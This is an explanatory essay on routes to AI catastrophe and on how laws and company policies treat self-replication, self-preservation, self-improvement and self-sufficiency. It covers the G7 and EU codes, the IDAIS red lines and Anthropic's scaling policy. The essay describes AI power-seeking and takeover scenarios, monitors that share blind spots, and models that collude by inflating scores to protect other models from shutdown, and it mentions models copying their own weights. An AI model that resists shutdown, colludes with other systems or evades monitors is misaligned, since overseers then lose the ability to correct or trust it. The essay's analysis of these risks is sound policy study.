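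Narayanan and Kapoor also object to probability estimates like Carlsmith's, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to base them on, as insurers have for car crashes. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements all but ruled out an impact.

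The risk is still worth studying despite the comparison. Astronomers kept measuring YR4 because they didn't know whether it would hit, and Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research on AI risks. But unlike an asteroid's path, AI can depend on what people believe about it, because developers decide what kind to build. Better measurements today therefore might not settle what a later system will do.

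### Would an AI that needs people cooperate with them?

An AI that depends on people has a reason not to harm them. Every AI system today depends on people, so this is a strong objection to scenarios in which an AI kills everyone within the next few years.

An AI's dependence on people is a weaker safeguard against a loss of control. The AI would need enough people to do certain jobs, but those people wouldn't have to be free or in charge. A dairy farmer depends on cows and takes good care of them, but doesn't let them run the farm. People could use this dependence against the AI only if enough of them refused to work at the same time. Some might keep working because the AI paid them well, or because they didn't know whom they were working for.

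An AI could also lose its reason to cooperate with people. Suppose it judges that turning on people today would leave it without electricity within a month. Once robots can run the power stations, the same AI with the same goal might judge that it could manage without people. Years of good behaviour before that point would be weak evidence of what it would do afterwards. AI systems will probably be able to pay for a server long before they are fully self-sufficient, so their dependence on people may allow time to find out what goals such systems have.

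### Would defenders and other AI systems stop it?

A system that tried to take power would face opposition from people, and probably from other AI systems. Carlsmith thinks humanity would more likely than not keep control, even if AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage. He expects serious failures to lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. Narayanan and Kapoor add that defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before an attacker finds them.

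Officials have little experience of cyberattacks by rogue AI agents, so RAND has run exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global attack of this kind.

Carlsmith sees several ways the defence could fail. If AI improved very quickly, people would have less time to learn from early failures. Safe AI might also cost more or do less than unsafe AI, which would put careful defenders at a disadvantage. Having many rival AI systems wouldn't necessarily protect people, because the rivals might all be seeking power. People could then be at the mercy of AI systems as a group, just as chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans even though no single human rules the world.

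The number of defenders matters less if they share weaknesses. Suppose five AI monitors each miss 20 per cent of sabotage attempts. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss the same attempt about 0.03 per cent of the time (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). If they run on the same model and have the same blind spot, the figure could be as high as 20 per cent. The monitors might also fail to report what they notice, as models did when they inflated scores to protect other models from shutdown. A mixture of different AI systems, simpler programs and human investigators would be harder to defeat.

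### Catastrophes that need none of the activities

People could use an AI to cause a catastrophe even if it never resisted shutdown or copied itself. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligent AI would give people, including easier ways to create dangerous technologies. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss the whole risk because they find rogue AI implausible.

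For example, a small group might use an obedient AI to design the diseases in RAND's scenario. The group would supply the objective and could do the laboratory work itself. An off-switch would not help if the group did not want to use it, and once the diseases were released, it would be too late for anyone else to switch the AI off. But the group, like an AI, would have difficulty reaching isolated survivors, so misuse could more easily kill a large part of humanity than all of it.

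Training the model to refuse such requests protects only partially, because many dangerous projects consist of steps that look harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a persuasive email, which could be an advertisement or part of a fraud. They would rely mainly on other defences, such as checks on people who order the materials for biological weapons.

Governments could also cause a disaster by giving AI a role in decisions about nuclear weapons. RAND considered this possibility, along with false information that persuades leaders to attack. A model that misclassified a harmless signal as incoming missiles could start a war without any goal of its own. RAND thinks such a war would probably leave survivors, but it would still be among the worst events in history.

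People might also lose control by giving it away. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* thinks that either a sudden takeover by a rogue AI or gradual disempowerment could end in extinction. In the gradual case, a bank might let AI approve its loans because this is cheaper, and a ministry might let it draft the budget. If people handed over 10 per cent of their remaining decisions each year, no single year would look like a takeover, but they would make only 35 per cent of their original decisions after ten years and 12 per cent after 20. People could still switch the systems off, but by then few people might know how to do the work without them.

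Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to slow this process, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They consider growing inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power more important risks than an AI takeover, but doubt that these would threaten humanity's existence. However, they accept that if a person has to approve every AI decision, the approval tends to become a formality or the firm loses out to a less careful competitor. They hope to avoid this with other forms of oversight, such as audits. If competition weakens those too, gradual disempowerment becomes more likely, even if the AI remains obedient.

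| Route to catastrophe | Activities it needs |
|---|---|
| AI seizes power (Carlsmith) | Self-preservation or another form of power-seeking, probably helped by copies or successors |
| AI kills everyone with diseases (RAND) | Self-sufficiency |
| Machines make the Earth uninhabitable (Landry and Ellen) | Self-sufficiency |
| People use AI to make weapons | None |
| AI contributes to a nuclear war by mistake | None |
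| People gradually hand over decisions | None |

Removing every tendency towards self-preservation, copying and self-improvement would therefore greatly weaken the case for a takeover but leave the last three routes open. Published estimates of the overall danger often don't separate these routes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of doom at 99.99 per cent, whereas LeCun considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Carlsmith's figure is easier to interpret because it covers only catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, not those in which AI gives the wrong people power.

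## How do laws and company rules treat these activities?

The G7, the European Union and groups of scientists have all named self-replication and self-improvement as risks, but most of the documents they produced are voluntary. Anthropic once treated replication as a trigger for stricter security, but it dropped that trigger and now has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. None of these rules mentions self-sufficiency.

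### The G7 code and the AI Act

In 2023 the governments of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed on the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which lists eleven actions for developers. Under the first, developers should test for several kinds of risk, including the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models".

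The G7 calls the code voluntary guidance, for use while governments work on more lasting rules. The code doesn't define self-replication or set a limit on it, and developers need only give the risk attention "as appropriate". Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* interpreted the code as tacit support for the view that AI could threaten humanity as nuclear war does, which is a strong conclusion to draw from voluntary guidance.

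*Recital 110* of the EU's 2024 AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, lists self-replication among the risks that international bodies had already identified. A recital explains why lawmakers passed a law and helps courts interpret it, but creates no duties of its own. Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models. A regulator could cite the recital if a company's assessment ignored self-replication.

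"Training other models" covers much ordinary work, since AI companies routinely use one model to write training examples for another or to grade its answers. The recital calls for this activity to be examined but does not prohibit it.

### The EU code of practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turned this general concern into a procedure. The European Commission appointed these independent experts to lead the drafting of the code's chapter on safety and security. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the drafters call the code a voluntary tool for complying with the EU AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must still meet its legal obligations in some other way, and signing is not conclusive proof that a company has met them.

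Every signatory to the code must examine four risks, including loss of control, which the code defines as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists self-replication, self-improvement, resistance to goal modification and the autonomous creation of AI models among the possible causes.

An appendix separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. It lists self-replication, self-improvement and the automation of AI research as capabilities, and power-seeking and harmful resistance to goal changes as propensities. A signatory therefore has to consider a model's ability to copy itself even if the model has never done so unasked. The propensities also include "colluding" with other AI systems, which could cover the models that protected other models from shutdown in experiments the following year. Samwald and colleagues count a model that moves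 its own weights out of secure storage as an insider threat, alongside industrial spies and disgruntled employees.

Before releasing a model, a signatory must write scenarios for how each risk could arise, test the model, estimate the risk and compare it with a scale of risk levels. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. It reports all this to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models.

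Companies set the scale themselves but must justify it. One company might require stronger safeguards once a model passes 20 per cent of replication tests, while another might wait until 80 per cent. The code contains no figure that would rule out either choice. Even so, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

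According to Pistillo's *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (2025), California's Senate Bill 53, which is now law, requires developers to assess and mitigate loss of control, and a bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would do the same. In China, the main standards body for cybersecurity and AI has warned that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend that includes recursive self-improvement, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), but the warning sets no limit.

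### Red lines

Some scientists want outright bans. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, produced a statement in Beijing. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #13* reports that 24 people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao and a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs.

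According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an AI must not "be able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve and help. The rule covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Under a separate red line, no system should act "to unduly increase its power and influence".

The statement has no legal force. The signatories asked governments to register large models and training runs, and to let developers sell abroad only if their home country's regulations meet a global standard. Developers would have to prove that their systems won't cross the lines. A later IDAIS statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, repeats that demand and would require developers to make their case to national authorities.

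The line on copying is very strict because the words "be able to" prohibit the ability to copy, not just the act. Nine months after the Beijing meeting, the Fudan researchers reported that two open-weight models could copy themselves when told to, and called this crossing the red line. The researchers had approved the copying, so the models had not escaped human control. But a model that can copy itself on request has that ability whether or not anyone approves. On that reading, developers crossed the line in 2024, and no authority was responsible for responding.

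In 2025, the signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, who included Nobel laureates, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms", but the text doesn't specify the lines. Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines* lists a ban on autonomous replication among the suggested red lines. A commenter on *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates* mentions another candidate, immediate termination, which would bear directly on self-preservation.

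A critic of the call objected that the central question is what the lines are. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the organisers, replied that the exact wording is delicate and must come from a dedicated negotiation. Leaving the wording open probably made the call easier to sign, but it gave governments nothing to test a model against. Governments had not reached an agreement by early December 2026.

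### How Anthropic dropped its replication threshold

Company rules have been more specific. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) named two sources of catastrophic risk, misuse and "autonomy and replication". It developed its replication tests in consultation with ARC Evals, which later became METR. The tests covered the basic skills a model would need to gather resources and survive in the real world if nobody tried to stop it.

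A model that succeeded on 50 per cent of the tasks would need stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. These included security that would probably stop criminals from stealing the weights. Anthropic promised to pause training if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time.

In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded its replication threshold to a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more tests and faster preparation, but would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had set the original threshold to have something in place while it worked out what the threats were. It had since concluded that replication at that level didn't justify ASL-3 safeguards. The October 2024 update also added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development, because such a system could make progress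 too fast for anyone to evaluate.

The timing looks awkward, since models were about to become much better at replication. By summer 2025 the best models scored above 60 per cent on the AI Security Institute's RepliBench. Its tasks differ from Anthropic's, so we can't say that a model would have crossed Anthropic's old 50 per cent threshold, but it seems likely. The change may have mattered little for security, because Anthropic later adopted the ASL-3 protections anyway, out of concern about chemical and biological weapons. METR also gave lower priority to a separate replication threshold.

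Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, has no replication threshold. The May 2025 version allowed Anthropic to deploy a model that had crossed a threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. Version 3 instead separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow those recommendations if other companies don't.

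Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. This is a real problem, but it applied just as much in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The policy now commits the company to delay development if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all its leading competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Neither condition covers a close race against careless rivals, where a pause would set the company back most. Governments have also borrowed from these frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act as examples.

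### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

The threshold for automated research shows how this works in practice. Anthropic will consider it crossed in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI capabilities are improving at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and progress seems likely to accelerate further.

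Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithms together normally made training 9 times as effective each year, they would have to make it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective in a year.

A revision in July 2026 clarified that the threshold is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI tools doubled it again, the overall pace would be the same as before, so the threshold would not be met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might just continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of an acceleration.

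METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026, which comes close to the second case. But the estimate is uncertain and can't show whether the pace will keep rising, so it isn't conclusive.

Anthropic makes the measurements and decides what they mean. Its staff write a risk report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on other companies' models being just as risky, the board and an independent trust must also approve it. An outside reviewer must examine the full report if a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer can publish criticism but can't block a release.

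If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of sabotage by employees or models. It also plans ambitious security projects and systematic tests of the model's tendencies. These measures do not automatically stop the model from doing research.

It is becoming harder to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. Tests can also miss abilities. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as prompting a model to reason step by step, though it thought the effect was probably small.

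### The November 2026 proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further than the policy in the autumn of 2026. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and some voluntary measures. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles, including outside evaluators with employee-like access and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

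As a small experiment towards that speed limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable AI. The wait gives staff time to test a model before it can influence its successor. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

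He seems to be right if the aim is to gain time. Over six generations of models, the waits would total 84 days, but research would continue during them because the previous model would still be available. If each new model made research 1.4 times as fast as the one before, 14 days with the old model would achieve as much as 10 days with the new one. Each wait would then set research back by four days, or 24 days over the six generations. The measure makes more sense as a chance to catch a dangerous model, if two weeks of testing is enough to find the problem.

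*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead in AI. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

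OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. The Next Web reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, want AI developers to agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit based on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning,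 which can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its prediction of ordinary text.

Both companies' measures depend on developers agreeing to them, and some of their leaders have asked for government help. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a 2026 statement in which senior figures from the main Western laboratories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

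### Gaps in the rules

The table shows where these documents name each activity.

| Activity | Documents that name it |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation | EU code, through shutdown and resistance to goal changes |
| Self-replication | G7 code, recital 110, EU code, Beijing statement |
| Spreading | None, as a separate activity |
| Self-sufficiency | None |
| Better intelligence | G7 code, recital 110, EU code, Beijing statement, Anthropic's policy |

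The rules on replication are the same for one copy as for a million. They apply mainly to developers, although hosting companies and internet providers would have to do much of the work to remove copies. Whether an outbreak dies out could depend on how quickly those companies act.

A few rules come close to covering self-sufficiency. Anthropic's 2023 tests included surviving in the real world, but an agent could do that with money and rented servers. The EU code lists the abilities to operate autonomously and control physical systems. A self-sufficient AI would need both, but a warehouse robot also has them to some degree. Anthropic's current research threshold mentions energy and robotics as fields where automation could be dangerous, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, because that is easier to assess and could speed up everything else.

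The omission of self-sufficiency is understandable while AI still depends on people for every power station and chip factory. But self-sufficiency is one of RAND's requirements for an AI to cause extinction, so governments may want some warning of it. They could track how much of the work in power stations, mines and robot factories people still do, which doesn't require testing any models.
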